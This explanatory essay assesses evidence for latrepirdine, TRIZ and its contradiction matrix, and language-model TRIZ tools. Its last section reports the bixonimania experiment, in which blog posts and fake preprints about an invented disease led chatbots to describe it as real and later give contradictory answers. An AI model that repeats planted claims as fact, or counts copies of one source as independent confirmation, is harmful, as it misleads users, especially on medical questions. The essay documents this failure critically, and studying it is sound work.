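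Latrepirdine may still have some effect on the brain. *Latrepirdine (Dimebon), a potent 5-HT7 receptor antagonist, modulates stress-mediated behaviors in rodents* (Dhull, Seth and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of the Russian trial and two later ones, in which patients on the drug had fewer symptoms such as anxiety and agitation. But the Russian trial's results are in dispute, and researchers who look at several outcomes after the main one has failed will sometimes find a benefit by chance.

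### What a careful judge could have believed

A judge who dismissed everything from the Soviet bloc would have been right about latrepirdine but wrong about cytisine, and one who accepted everything would also have been wrong about one of the two drugs. The table shows what a more careful judge could have known just before the large trials.

| | Cytisine in 2010 | Latrepirdine in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
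| Largest placebo-controlled trial | 1,214 smokers | 183 patients |
| Quality of the trials | Mostly poor | Good |
| Where the main results appeared | Mostly Eastern European journals | *The Lancet* |
| How the drug was thought to work | One known type of receptor | Several competing theories |
| Similar drug already shown to work | Varenicline | None |
| Other drugs for the same problem | Several worked | Most recent candidates had failed |

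Latrepirdine looks better in the second and third rows. Its trial was better designed than the old cytisine trials, and was published in a famous journal by well-known authors. A model that relied on authority metadata would probably have wrongly ranked latrepirdine above cytisine.

The last two rows give the best reasons to have favoured cytisine. Nicotine patches, bupropion and varenicline had all helped smokers quit, so another drug for quitting had a reasonable chance of working. For Alzheimer's disease, US regulators had approved no new drug since 2003, and two well-funded drugs, tramiprosate and tarenflurbil, had failed in large trials in 2007 and 2008.

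The known mechanism is a weaker reason than it looks, because researchers can nearly always suggest how a drug might work. Tramiprosate and tarenflurbil both had respectable theories behind them. For cytisine, large trials in people had shown that a drug with the same mechanism worked. Latrepirdine had too many proposed mechanisms, and Dhull and colleagues list ones involving histamine, serotonin, glutamate receptors, mitochondria and others. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody had published tests of the drug's effects on the disease process in living animals before the large trial.

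We can turn these considerations into rough credences, though the inputs are guesses. Suppose varenicline's success justified starting with a 60% credence that cytisine works. It could not justify much more, because a similar drug may still fail if too little of it reaches the brain. If East German and Bulgarian researchers published as few negative trials as Soviet researchers did, the old trials deserve little weight, perhaps a combined likelihood ratio of 2. That would raise the odds from 1.5 to 3, or a credence of 75%.

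For latrepirdine, suppose one in ten Alzheimer's drugs at that stage worked, and that a trial like the Russian one would be positive for 80% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The 10% allows for undetected bias as well as chance. The positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that latrepirdine works from 10% to 47%. The probability would rise to only 31% if 20% of ineffective drugs got such a result, and to 64% if 5% did.

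A careful judge could therefore have thought cytisine only somewhat more likely to work than latrepirdine. Betting on latrepirdine in 2009 was not foolish, but one trial with 183 patients was too little evidence to be sure it would work.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Anyone who draws up such a table knows how the trials ended and can choose rows and guesses that fit the results. If latrepirdine had succeeded and cytisine had failed, latrepirdine's *Lancet* trial and year-long benefit would look like obvious signs of a good drug, and cytisine's old trials and unchecked reports of quitting would look like obvious warnings.

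Two cases also can't show that the method works. The judge above gave cytisine a 75% chance of success and latrepirdine a 53% chance of failure, and so gave the actual pair of results a probability of about 40%. Someone who put both drugs at 50% would have given it 25%. The judge's probability was only 1.6 times as high, which is weak evidence that the judge knew anything useful. A fair test would need dozens of drugs, with probabilities recorded before the results of the large trials were known.

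A Russian trial has revived latrepirdine, and a larger one will not finish until 2027, so there is now a chance to record a credence before its results are known.

### The new Russian trial

*Efficacy and safety of DMB-I (latrepirdine) therapy in mild to moderate dementia* (Gorin, Pozdnyakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of DMB-I, a new crystal form of latrepirdine. The researchers randomly assigned 135 patients at seven Russian sites to 60 mg a day, 30 mg a day or a placebo for 26 weeks. All patients also took memantine, an approved Alzheimer's drug.

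Patients on the higher dose improved 3.36 points more on the ADAS-cog than those on placebo, with a plausible range of 0.37 to 6.35. In a pooled analysis that the researchers cite, the benefit of donepezil was about 2 points. The range includes a benefit too small to notice and one far larger than any standard drug provides. The researchers had planned the trial expecting a difference of 5.7 points.

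The lower dose did 2.41 points better than the placebo, with a range from 5.46 better to 0.65 worse. Because the researchers tested two doses, each needed a p-value below about 0.0125, a stricter threshold than usual. The higher dose met it (0.006), but the lower dose did not (0.0376). The main text is correct that the lower dose did not differ significantly from the placebo.

The abstract nonetheless claims efficacy for both doses. The lower dose passed the usual 5% threshold in a secondary analysis of the same test, and it may well work if the higher dose does, since the two did not differ significantly. But researchers set a trial's threshold in advance so that they can't choose a more convenient analysis later.

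The abstract also claims that both doses improved daily living, but the paper's results contradict this. Only the higher dose was significantly better than the placebo on that scale, and only at 12 weeks, when the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). By 26 weeks, it was no longer significant. A model that read only the abstract would repeat both claims to users.

Doctors' ratings of overall improvement favoured both doses, and were statistically stronger than the ADAS-cog results. But there was no detectable benefit for quality of life or on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. In the 2008 trial, by contrast, every outcome favoured the drug.

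The paper also has two smaller slips. The text gives the lower dose's advantage as 2.52 points, but that is the group's improvement before subtracting the placebo group's. It also gives the group sizes as 46, 43 and 46, while the results list 47, 42 and 46 patients at the start. Neither slip changes the main finding, but both suggest that nobody checked the paper very closely.

### Registration, recruitment and money

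Researchers are supposed to register a trial before it starts, so that readers can check whether they changed the main outcome after seeing the data. Gorin and colleagues acknowledge that they registered theirs late. According to Syfrah, a website that copies the US trial registry, the first patient enrolled on 27 December 2023 and the researchers submitted the registration two months later.

This is less serious than it sounds, because treatment lasted 26 weeks and no patient could have finished it before late June 2024. The researchers could not have chosen the main outcome by looking at the final results unless they edited the record afterwards. A model with web access can check whether they did, because the registry keeps old versions of each record. The main outcome on the current record matches the one in the paper.

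The recruitment is more unusual, because every participant was already a patient of one of the doctors running the trial. The researchers say this allowed "more targeted patient selection" and made patients less likely to drop out. They screened 138 people and enrolled 135 of them, so the doctors must have known in advance who would qualify.

Choosing familiar patients can't by itself explain why the higher-dose group did better, because a computer system assigned patients to groups at random. But it makes the results harder to apply to other patients. Familiarity could also have biased the results if the doctors could guess who was taking the drug, since they might then have rated those patients more kindly or encouraged them more during the tests.

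Patients and doctors may have been able to tell who was taking latrepirdine. Aris (2026), in *From Soviet antihistamine to Alzheimer's breakthrough*, reports that the drug's only side effect was a mild aftertaste. The drug and placebo tablets looked identical, but Gorin and colleagues don't report whether they tasted the same, or whether patients and doctors were asked to guess who was taking the drug. The trial also recorded dizziness and sleepiness, although side effects overall were about as common with the placebo as with the drug.

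The researchers had a financial interest in the result. MedPath's *DMB-I in the Treatment of Alzheimer Type Dementia*, another copy of the registry record, lists the British company Bigespas as the trial's main sponsor. Boris Gorin, the paper's first author, works for Bigespas and told Aris that the company might partner with a large drug company, sell itself or go public. This is a reason to look harder for bias, but the same concern applies to cytisine, since Achieve paid for the ORCA trials.

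Gorin also told Aris that DMB-I is "way more effective than memantine". The trial can't support that claim, because nobody in it took DMB-I without memantine. It tested whether adding DMB-I to memantine is better than adding a placebo.

### Does the crystal form explain the earlier failure?

The two large failed trials count heavily against latrepirdine unless DMB-I differs in some important way, as Gorin and colleagues argue it does. A drug's molecules can pack into different crystals, called polymorphs, which may dissolve at different speeds. If the earlier trials used a form that patients absorbed poorly, too little of the drug may have reached their brains.

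This does happen with some drugs. But the molecule is the same in every form, and the crystal is gone once it dissolves, so the form can matter only by changing how much of the drug the body absorbs, or how fast.

The evidence comes from a rat study by Gorin, Tukhovskaya and colleagues (2023), *Differences in bioavailability and cognitive-enhancing activity exerted by different crystal polymorphs*. They gave rats six forms of latrepirdine, labelled A to F (form E is DMB-I), and measured how much reached the blood and brain over two hours. They also gave other rats scopolamine, a drug that briefly blocks memory, and taught them that entering a dark chamber brings an electric shock. A rat that remembered the shock the next day would wait longer before going in. Healthy rats waited 177 seconds on average, and rats given only scopolamine waited 45.

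| Form | Exposure in the blood | Exposure in the brain | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 3,756 | 44 |
| B | 479 | 3,899 | 68 |
| C | 644 | 2,804 | 104 |
| D | 1,167 | 7,536 | 50 |
| E (DMB-I) | 959 | 6,422 | 159 |
| F | 608 | 4,543 | 102 |

The researchers correctly report that form E protected memory far better than the others. They also write in their abstract that form E reached the blood and brain in the largest amounts, but their figures show that form D did. Rats given form D had at least as much of the drug in their brains as those given form E, yet they remembered hardly better than rats given no latrepirdine. Form C reached the brain in the smallest amounts but protected memory second best. Across the six forms, the rank correlation between brain exposure and memory is only 0.03.

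If absorption explained the benefit, form D should have worked about as well as form E. The measurements varied a lot from rat to rat, so form E may still be absorbed better or faster than form D. Form E's success could also be partly luck, since each memory group had only eight rats. Rats that swallow a drug in corn oil may also absorb it differently from people who take a tablet.

The explanation also fits poorly with the 2008 trial. Gorin told Aris that he found the new form around 2019, so the patients in 2008 presumably took an older one, and they seemed to benefit greatly. The explanation can account for both results only if the first Russian trial used a well-absorbed form and the multinational trial a poorly absorbed one. Gorin and colleagues give no evidence of which form either trial used. Measurements of the drug in the patients' blood, if anyone took them, would be far more informative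 than data from rats.

### A credence to check in 2027

How likely DMB-I is to work depends largely on whether the earlier failures apply to it. If the crystal form makes no difference, a reader might reasonably have put the chance of success at 5% before the new trial. If DMB-I is in effect a new drug, the estimate would be closer to the 10% assumed above for an Alzheimer's drug at that stage.

Nominally, a useless drug had at most a 2.5% chance of passing at either dose, but that figure accounts only for chance, not bias. The trial was small, took place in one country, used the doctors' own patients and didn't check whether people had guessed who got the drug, so 20% may be more realistic. If a drug that works would pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the credence that the drug works from 5% to 17%, or from 10% to 31%. The rat data are a poor reason to start from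 10%, so a final credence near 20% seems fair.

Bigespas has already begun a larger trial. MediFind, which copies registry records, lists a target of 450 patients, a start date of 20 November 2025 and an expected finish in May 2027. The trial will last a year for each patient and include a group taking DMB-I without memantine, so it can compare the two drugs. A clear benefit would justify a much higher credence. But all 12 sites are in Russia and the sponsor is the same, so the trial would not meet Brucki's 2008 request for a large trial in other countries.

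## TRIZ, a Soviet method of invention

Cytisine and latrepirdine each raised a question that a trial could settle: do patients on the drug do better than patients on a placebo? A method is harder to judge than a finding. An engineer who follows TRIZ, a Soviet procedure for solving technical problems, may come up with a good idea, but she might have had the same idea without it, or a better one with some other method. TRIZ is also several claims in one, and some could be true while others are false. (The name is the Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving".)

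### From invention records to seminars

Genrich Altshuller (1926–1998) was a Soviet inventor and science-fiction writer. From 1946 he assessed proposed inventions for the navy's Caspian flotilla, and noticed a pattern in many technical problems, where improving one property of a machine made another worse. In 1950 he wrote to Stalin criticising how the country handled inventions, according to The TRIZ Journal, and the authorities held him in a labour camp until 1954.

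*The Psychology of Inventive Creativity* (Altshuller and Shapiro, 1956), published in a Soviet psychology journal, set out the central idea of TRIZ, that an inventor should look for the contradiction that blocks progress and remove its cause. Its main example was a cooling suit for mine rescuers, which Altshuller and Shapiro designed for a competition in 1949. More coolant would make the suit last longer but also make it heavier, and the limit was 8 to 10 kg because rescuers already carried breathing apparatus weighing 12 to 14 kg. Altshuller and Shapiro designed the suit to supply oxygen as well, using liquid oxygen that cooled the wearer as it evaporated and was then breathed. Without separate breathing apparatus, the suit could weigh 20 to 22 kg. Projects based on this idea won first and second prize.

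The paper describes a systematic study of Soviet and foreign invention records but doesn't say how many. Later accounts usually say that Altshuller screened 200,000 patent abstracts and selected 40,000 of the more inventive ones. *Enhancing Creativity in 3D Generative Design via a TRIZ-Inspired Text-to-CAD Framework* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of patents behind TRIZ in the millions. A model should be careful about citing either figure as a measure of the evidence, because a large collection of patents proves little unless someone tests the patterns found in it on other patents.

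TRIZ then spread mostly through teaching. The first seminar was held in 1958, according to the website Theories About Engineering, and Altshuller went on to set up schools and write many books. *The theory of inventive problems solving returns to the practice* (Serkin and Stroh, 2017) reports that TRIZ was almost forgotten in the 1990s and then regained popularity. Meanwhile, emigrants from the former Soviet Union had taken it abroad, some as consultants. Refereed journals now publish studies of TRIZ, but practitioners still write largely for one another. *TRIZ in Evolution* (TRIZ Developers Summit, 2023), a collection from conferences that continue Altshuller's seminars, prints every paper as its authors wrote it.

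### One problem worked through

The best-known version of the method uses a table called the contradiction matrix. Its rows list 39 properties that an engineer might want to improve, such as speed or strength, and its columns list the same 39 as properties that might get worse. Most cells contain the numbers of up to four of the 40 "inventive principles".

Suppose an engineer wants a stronger tubular frame for a seat. Thicker tubes would add strength but also weight, so the contradiction is between strength (property 14) and the weight of a moving object (property 1). That cell lists four principles:

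- Segmentation (1) means dividing an object into parts. The engineer could build the frame from separate sections and thicken only those that carry the most load.
- Anti-weight (8) means offsetting weight with lift or buoyancy, which is little use in a seat.
- Dynamics (15) means letting parts move or adjust. A joint that gives slightly could spread a sudden load.
- Composite materials (40) would suggest replacing the metal tubes with carbon fibre.

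The engineer still has to turn a hint into a design and calculate whether it will hold. Before the lookup, she also had to decide whether to treat the seat as moving or stationary, because the matrix lists the weight of a stationary object separately and she would read a different cell.

### Three claims and how to test them

| Claim | A test that it could fail |
|---|---|
| TRIZ helps people generate ideas | Assign people at random to TRIZ, another method or no method, and have judges score the ideas without knowing which method produced them |
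| Inventions follow a small set of principles, and the matrix shows which ones suit a problem | Take patents granted after the matrix was finished, and see whether its suggestions match them better than an equal number of generally popular principles |
| Technical systems evolve by laws | Record dated forecasts based on the laws, and compare them with forecasts by engineers who don't use them |

A user who asks a model whether TRIZ "works" probably wants to know whether it helps people come up with ideas. Evidence that it does would not show that TRIZ's laws are real, because a set of prompts can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

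### Does TRIZ help people think of ideas?

*Effect of TRIZ on the creativity of engineering students* (2016) reports on 121 first-year students and a six-week course. The researchers found that the course strongly improved how well students analysed problems and chose and carried out a strategy, and that their designs became more creative. But the researchers did not assign students to groups at random. They adjusted for scores on earlier design work, but that can't remove every difference between groups, such as a keener teacher. Six weeks of practice with almost any method might also have helped.

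Chulvi, González-Cruz and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of the type of idea-generation method on the creativity of solutions*, compared TRIZ directly with other methods. Sixteen teams of three, made up of designers and engineers, each designed an office table for both sitting and standing. Some used the contradiction matrix and others used SCAMPER, a checklist of questions such as "What can be combined?" Six experts scored the results:

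| Method | Teams | Novelty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIZ matrix | 7 | 0.404 | 0.683 |
| SCAMPER | 7 | 0.279 | 0.693 |
| Brainstorming | 1 | 0.836 | 0.549 |
| No method | 1 | 0.247 | 0.479 |

The TRIZ teams produced more novel designs than the SCAMPER teams, and about equally useful ones. Chulvi and colleagues also conclude that any method is better than none, but only one team worked without a method. The most novel design came from the only brainstorming team, so it is similarly weak evidence for brainstorming. The researchers report that the method had a statistically significant effect on utility. Since TRIZ and SCAMPER scored almost the same, that effect must have come mainly from the brainstorming team and the team without a method.

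TRIZ practitioners could fairly object that these teams received ten minutes of instruction, which is too little to test a method that takes months to learn. *TRIZ as innovation management tool* (Teplov, Chechurin and Podmetina, 2017) reviewed the academic literature and found that solutions are subjective and depend on the user's earlier experience. But if only experienced users do well with TRIZ, their experience may explain their results, rather than TRIZ.

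The wording of the principles matters too. *Enhancing engineering creativity with automated formulation of elementary solution principles* describes 194 experiments in which students generated almost 1.5 times as many ideas when the principles named the actual parts of the problem instead of using general words like "object" or "action". This is useful for teaching TRIZ, but it compares two versions of TRIZ, so it doesn't show whether TRIZ works better than other methods.

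*Evaluating TRIZ as a Provider of Provocative Stimuli* describes a more revealing experiment. Researchers gave participants either the real matrix or one filled in at random, to test the hypothesis that random principles prompt ideas just as well. They had noticed in earlier work that every principle required a mental leap, and that different principles could lead to the same idea. If the random matrix did as well as the real one, TRIZ could still help people, but picking its principles at random would help just as much.

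### Do inventions follow forty principles?

Almost any invention fits at least one of the forty principles, because some are so broad. "Parameter changes", for example, covers changes in temperature, concentration, flexibility and much else. The claim can be tested only by using the contradiction to predict which principle an invention uses.

The consultant Darrell Mann has tried this several times. In *Assessing The Accuracy Of The Contradiction Matrix For Recent Mechanical Inventions* (Mann, 2002), 32 students at the University of Bath each chose about four recent mechanical patents. For each patent, they identified the contradiction and the principles the inventor had used, then checked whether the matrix listed those principles for that contradiction. For a tubular seat frame with the contradiction described above, they decided that the inventor had used segmentation and dynamics, both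 of which are in the cell. Overall, the matrix listed 48% of the principles inventors had used.

Mann concludes that in 48% of cases the matrix would have led the inventor to the patented solution. This goes too far, since a principle like "segmentation" is a long way from a finished seat frame. For comparison, four principles picked at random from the forty would match 10% of the time, so the matrix easily beats pure chance. But some principles are much more popular than others. Segmentation, moving to another dimension, parameter changes and dynamics account for about 70 of the roughly 180 uses of principles in Mann's table.

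An engineer who ignored the matrix and always tried those four principles would have matched about 39%. This comparison slightly favours the four principles, because they were chosen from the same patents they are tested on. But the matrix also had an advantage, since it often suggested more than four principles when a patent involved several contradictions. Most of its apparent success could come from listing popular principles often.

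An analysis of problems people had solved with TRIZ supports the same conclusion. The matrix would have supported the solution in only 8 of 42 cases from well-known TRIZ books and other sources, while four principles were enough for almost 60% of the cases.

*Updating TRIZ* (Mann, 2009) found that the original matrix did much worse on 100 patents granted on 8 July 2008, mostly in electronics and software. It predicted 18% of the principles, compared with 96% for a version from 2003. In larger samples, the original's score for mechanical patents fell from 44% in 2005 to 36% in 2008. The original matrix may be out of date, as Mann argues, because it was built on old machines. That would not refute the principles themselves.

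The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because Mann helped design the 2003 matrix and also oversaw the analysis. The new matrix can also offer more suggestions. For a camera that warns of blur by comparing successive images, it listed eight principles, while the original listed three. Mann matched the camera to principle 37, which originally meant "thermal expansion" but he now reads as "relative change". An analyst who expects a match can often find one when labels can be interpreted this loosely.

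Mann tried to limit this problem by classifying each patent before looking at the matrix, and by having analysts occasionally check each other's work. A stronger safeguard would be to have two people who don't know the matrix classify every patent separately, and to report how often they agree.

Practitioners make more modest claims for the matrix than some of its promoters do. Mann calls it a useful starting point, and MATRIZ's *Contradiction matrix*, a guide from the international TRIZ association, tells users that solutions may lie outside the listed principles. *Matrix 2022*, a later revision, acknowledges that the principles vary in how well they work and how hard they are to apply. These warnings are sensible, but they also make it harder to recognise when the matrix fails. No result can count against the matrix if good solutions that use the listed principles are taken as evidence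 for it and good solutions found elsewhere are not taken as evidence against it.

### Do technical systems evolve by laws?

Altshuller and Shapiro illustrated their laws with the bicycle. Pedals on the front wheel made it faster, which created a need for brakes. Better brakes allowed larger wheels, which eventually became dangerous. A chain drive then gave the same speed with smaller wheels. In their account, one part always develops ahead of the others until a contradiction stops progress, and an invention removes the contradiction.

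The account describes the bicycle well, but it was written long after the chain drive had become standard. In the history of almost any machine, some parts improved faster than others. The bicycle would support a law only if someone had used that law before the chain drive existed to predict more than that riders would want something safer.

Mann's 2009 paper shows how much freedom the laws allow. Since 2005, Mann's team had revised two trends of technical evolution and added three more, including one for sustainable design. Mann also reports finding no general way to tell which trends matter, because the same step can be a breakthrough in one industry and trivial in another. Revising a theory in response to new patents is reasonable, but those patents can't then count as successful predictions. The Summit's members now also apply the laws to companies and digital services, which gives them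 more places to look for examples but doesn't make the laws easier to test.

### What industrial users report

Samsung, Intel, Ford and many other companies have used TRIZ. One report credits it with a return of more than $212.5 million at Intel over 21 months. Figures like this show that a company valued the projects, but not what the same engineers would have achieved on the same problems in the same time without TRIZ.

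*Tools of Theory of Inventive Problem Solving Used for Process Improvement* (Sojka and Lepsik, 2025) collects published case studies in which companies used TRIZ to improve a process, usually to save time. The average improvement was about 50%, and in the cases that used contradictions and principles, the gains ranged from a few per cent to 100%. These cases don't show how often TRIZ fails, because a team whose project failed has little reason to publish. As with the Soviet drug trials, one more published success is therefore almost no further evidence that TRIZ works.

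Sojka and Lepsik also found no clear link between the size of the improvement and which TRIZ tools a team used, or how many. They conclude that any of the tools can bring radical improvement. It is equally possible that the tools made little difference and that a team with time and permission to fix a bad process would have improved it anyway. The samples for most tools were too small to tell.

Academic critics still see some value in TRIZ. Mohammadi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and enablers of TRIZ*, found limitations in its logic and tools but thought it could help designers think. Their evidence comes from existing publications, so it shares many of the gaps in that literature.

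### Agreement inside a school

Practitioners broadly agree that TRIZ works, and a model might count their agreement as evidence. How much it counts depends on whether people who disagreed could say so. Soviet biologists could not safely disagree with Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then closed genetics laboratories and dismissed geneticists, and several prominent scientists publicly recanted. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, one of Lysenko's best-known opponents, had already died in prison in 1943. Soviet biologists would have had to endorse Lysenko's theory whether it was true or false, so their agreement was almost no evidence for it (a likelihood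 ratio close to 1).

Altshuller worked under the same government, but as its prisoner, and there is no sign that it forced engineers to accept TRIZ. His 1956 paper quotes Marx, as many Soviet papers did, but that has no bearing on whether the suit it describes keeps a rescuer cool. The reasons to discount agreement about TRIZ are more ordinary. People who found it useless have mostly stopped attending the conferences, and some who remain earn their living by teaching it. Neither a method's Soviet origin nor its supporters' sincerity settles whether it works.

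### Language models that carry out the steps

In 2009 Mann doubted that software could find the contradiction in a patent, because the text often doesn't state it. Language models can now name a contradiction for almost any problem. *Sociotechnical Approach to Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence (E-GenAI)* (2024) describes AutoTRIZ, an early system in which a model takes a user's problem, identifies the contradiction, uses the matrix to find principles and writes solutions.

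A TRIZ analysis can name the wrong contradiction. The same paper describes a retailer that wants to be more efficient while spending less on stock. It classifies the reduction in cost as "measurement accuracy", one of the 39 standard properties, and then finds that two of the principles don't apply to the problem. A user who doesn't know the matrix may miss a mismatch like this when the explanation is fluent.

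*IdeaForge* (2026) gives the model even more freedom, letting it name the property to improve, the property that gets worse and two principles that resolve the conflict. The paper describes the resulting patent claims as grounded in TRIZ rather than freely generated. But because the model chooses the principles, it could generate an idea first and then pick principles to match.

Lee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same cell that the seat-frame engineer used. They first asked the model to write code for a chair with four legs and a rectangular backrest. They then gave it the contradiction between strength and weight, along with the four principles, and it produced several designs that were 4.0% to 14.7% lighter. The original request hadn't asked for a light chair, so simply asking for one might have saved as much weight.

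They also say that the new chairs kept their structural integrity, but the checks they list are that the code ran, the chair model remained editable and its geometry was valid. They left the simulation of engineering performance to future work, so they haven't shown that the lighter chairs can hold a person's weight.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI in TRIZ* (Phadnis and Torkkeli, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a real problem that a TRIZ team had worked on in 2020. A company had switched its laboratory pipette racks to a recyclable plastic, PET, but the new racks crumpled during steam sterilisation at 120°C. The researchers put the company's description of the problem into commercial software that writes TRIZ-style prompts, then gave the software's output to GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 50 ideas and combined them into five general approaches, three of which resembled the team's.

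Two of those three were nearly the same idea, since both mixed heat-resistant particles such as silica into the PET. The comparison also wasn't blind, because a researcher who had worked on the original project ran the AI version. Some answers needed a lot of checking. GPT-4o recommended blending in PEEK, a plastic that costs many times as much as PET, and still said that the rack could meet its target cost of $0.60.

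Phadnis and Torkkeli think the combination is useful for finding early ideas but can't replace a full TRIZ project. They acknowledge that the experiment involved no TRIZ beyond the prompt. They didn't ask GPT-4o the same question in plain words, so its answers mostly reflect information about plastics from its training.

Language models could make a proper test of TRIZ much cheaper. Researchers could give one model a hundred engineering problems in three versions: with the principles from the correct cell of the matrix, with the same number of principles chosen at random, and with an equally long request for varied ideas. Engineers would then score the answers without knowing which version had produced each one. If the correct principles beat the random ones, that would be evidence for the matrix. If both beat the plain request by the same amount, the principles would be useful prompts, but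 choosing them with the matrix would make no difference.

The model's training data probably included material on TRIZ, so even the plain request wouldn't be entirely free of its influence. The results also might not apply to people, since a model trained on thousands of solutions may need less prompting than an engineer who is stuck on one.

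## Self-published claims that chatbots endorsed

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania to show her students where language models get their information. It took about four weeks to get from two blog posts into the answers of commercial chatbots. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. It is an unusually clear case of models amplifying unsound work, because nobody can argue that the disease might turn out to be real.

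### How an invented disease spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | Two blog posts about bixonimania appear on Medium, a site where anyone can publish |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe bixonimania as real |
| 15 April 2024 | Osmanovic Thunström's team submits a fake paper to a preprint server |
| 26 April 2024 | The server posts it |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity, an AI search engine, tells a user how common the disease is |
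| 6 May 2024 | The server posts a second fake paper |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the second paper |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease probably made up, then a few days later calls it real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

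Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes some of the early answers. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, which screens give off. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

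A patient who described only her symptoms would probably have heard about ordinary causes first. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she mentioned only pink eyelids, chatbots suggested causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

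### Which source did the chatbots use?

Copilot and Gemini gave their answers two days before the team submitted the first fake paper, so they can't have learned of the disease from either preprint. The blog posts are the most likely source. They had been online for only about four weeks, and developers usually need months to train and release a model, so the chatbots probably found the posts by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers more to training data, particularly Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. That may be right for later models, but it doesn't explain the first answers well.

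Copilot may not have used a source, since a model can call an unfamiliar disease "intriguing and relatively rare" from its name alone. Gemini's answer is better evidence that it had found the posts, because the name gives no hint that blue light was the supposed cause. But if the question mentioned blue light, Gemini could have taken the cause from there.

The best sign that a preprint influenced an answer comes from Perplexity. According to La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026), Perplexity put the prevalence of bixonimania at one person in 90,000. Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates the answer to 27 April 2024. The same figure appears in the abstract of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the fake paper that had gone online the day before. The match is not conclusive, because one of the blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?",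 may have given the same number.

Osmanovic Thunström had expected the chatbots to ignore the preprints, which she calls "academia's sort of tabloids", and doubted that a few blog posts would be enough to mislead them. If the posts were enough, a model that distrusted preprints would still have made the first mistakes.

### What a careful reader would have noticed

The two papers contain open admissions that they are fake. The first reports that its image-recognition program detected bixonimania with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), claims to be a randomised trial of "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit their funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

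Neither abstract contains the confessions, though, so a chatbot that read only the abstracts would have missed them. It could still have noticed scientific mistakes. Both abstracts give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red. The second abstract also reports a stronger effect in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z. The Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has only types I to VI.

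The full text of the supposed trial also contains implausible numbers. Participants rated the pinkness of their eyelids from 1 to 10. The group exposed to blue light started with an average of 7 and rose by 3, so everyone in it must have ended at 10. The groups' averages also differed widely before the exposure began (7 against 4), which almost never happens when researchers assign 100 people at random.

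The first paper recommends considering programs like its own when doctors assess new patients. Its figures contradict that advice. The program supposedly recognises 94% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.10, or 9.4. With one case in every 90,000 people, the odds after a positive result are:

1/89,999 × 9.4 ≈ 1/9,600

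So a doctor who tested 90,000 people would get about 9,000 false alarms and probably one real case. The program would be nearly useless for screening even if the disease existed and the program worked as described.

A model can make these checks without recognising Sideshow Bob, and it should make the same ones on honest papers. They are also more useful than recognising jokes when a paper is a real fraud, because it wouldn't contain any. A competent fraud would also get the wavelengths right, so passing the checks is only modest evidence that a paper is genuine.

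### A peer-reviewed article cites the fake paper

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In one sentence of the discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the second fake paper.

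Nothing else in the article depends on the disease. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones, which may be why a paper about screens looked relevant. The citation can't show whether the researchers had read the preprint or found the reference somewhere else, such as from a chatbot.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, though she doesn't compare their answers from before and after the article appeared.

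By the end of 2024, a search could have turned up two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article that all treated bixonimania as real. A model that counted these as five independent sources would have become more confident with each one, but all five go back to the same invention. The journal article, by Banchhor and colleagues, didn't report any patients with the disease, so it should have added almost nothing to a reader's confidence that the disease was real.

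The editor-in-chief retracted it sixteen months after publication, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the editorial staff had lost confidence in the work. The researchers disagreed with the decision. The preprint server's notice, *Withdrawn*, is dated almost two years after the second paper went online. For most of that time, a model that looked for a retraction would have found none, so the absence of one was very weak evidence that the work was sound.

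### Later answers and the companies' replies

In March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it treated bixonimania as a real disease, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Chance, a change of wording or different search results could each explain the reversal. A user who asked only once could not have known that the answer was so unstable.

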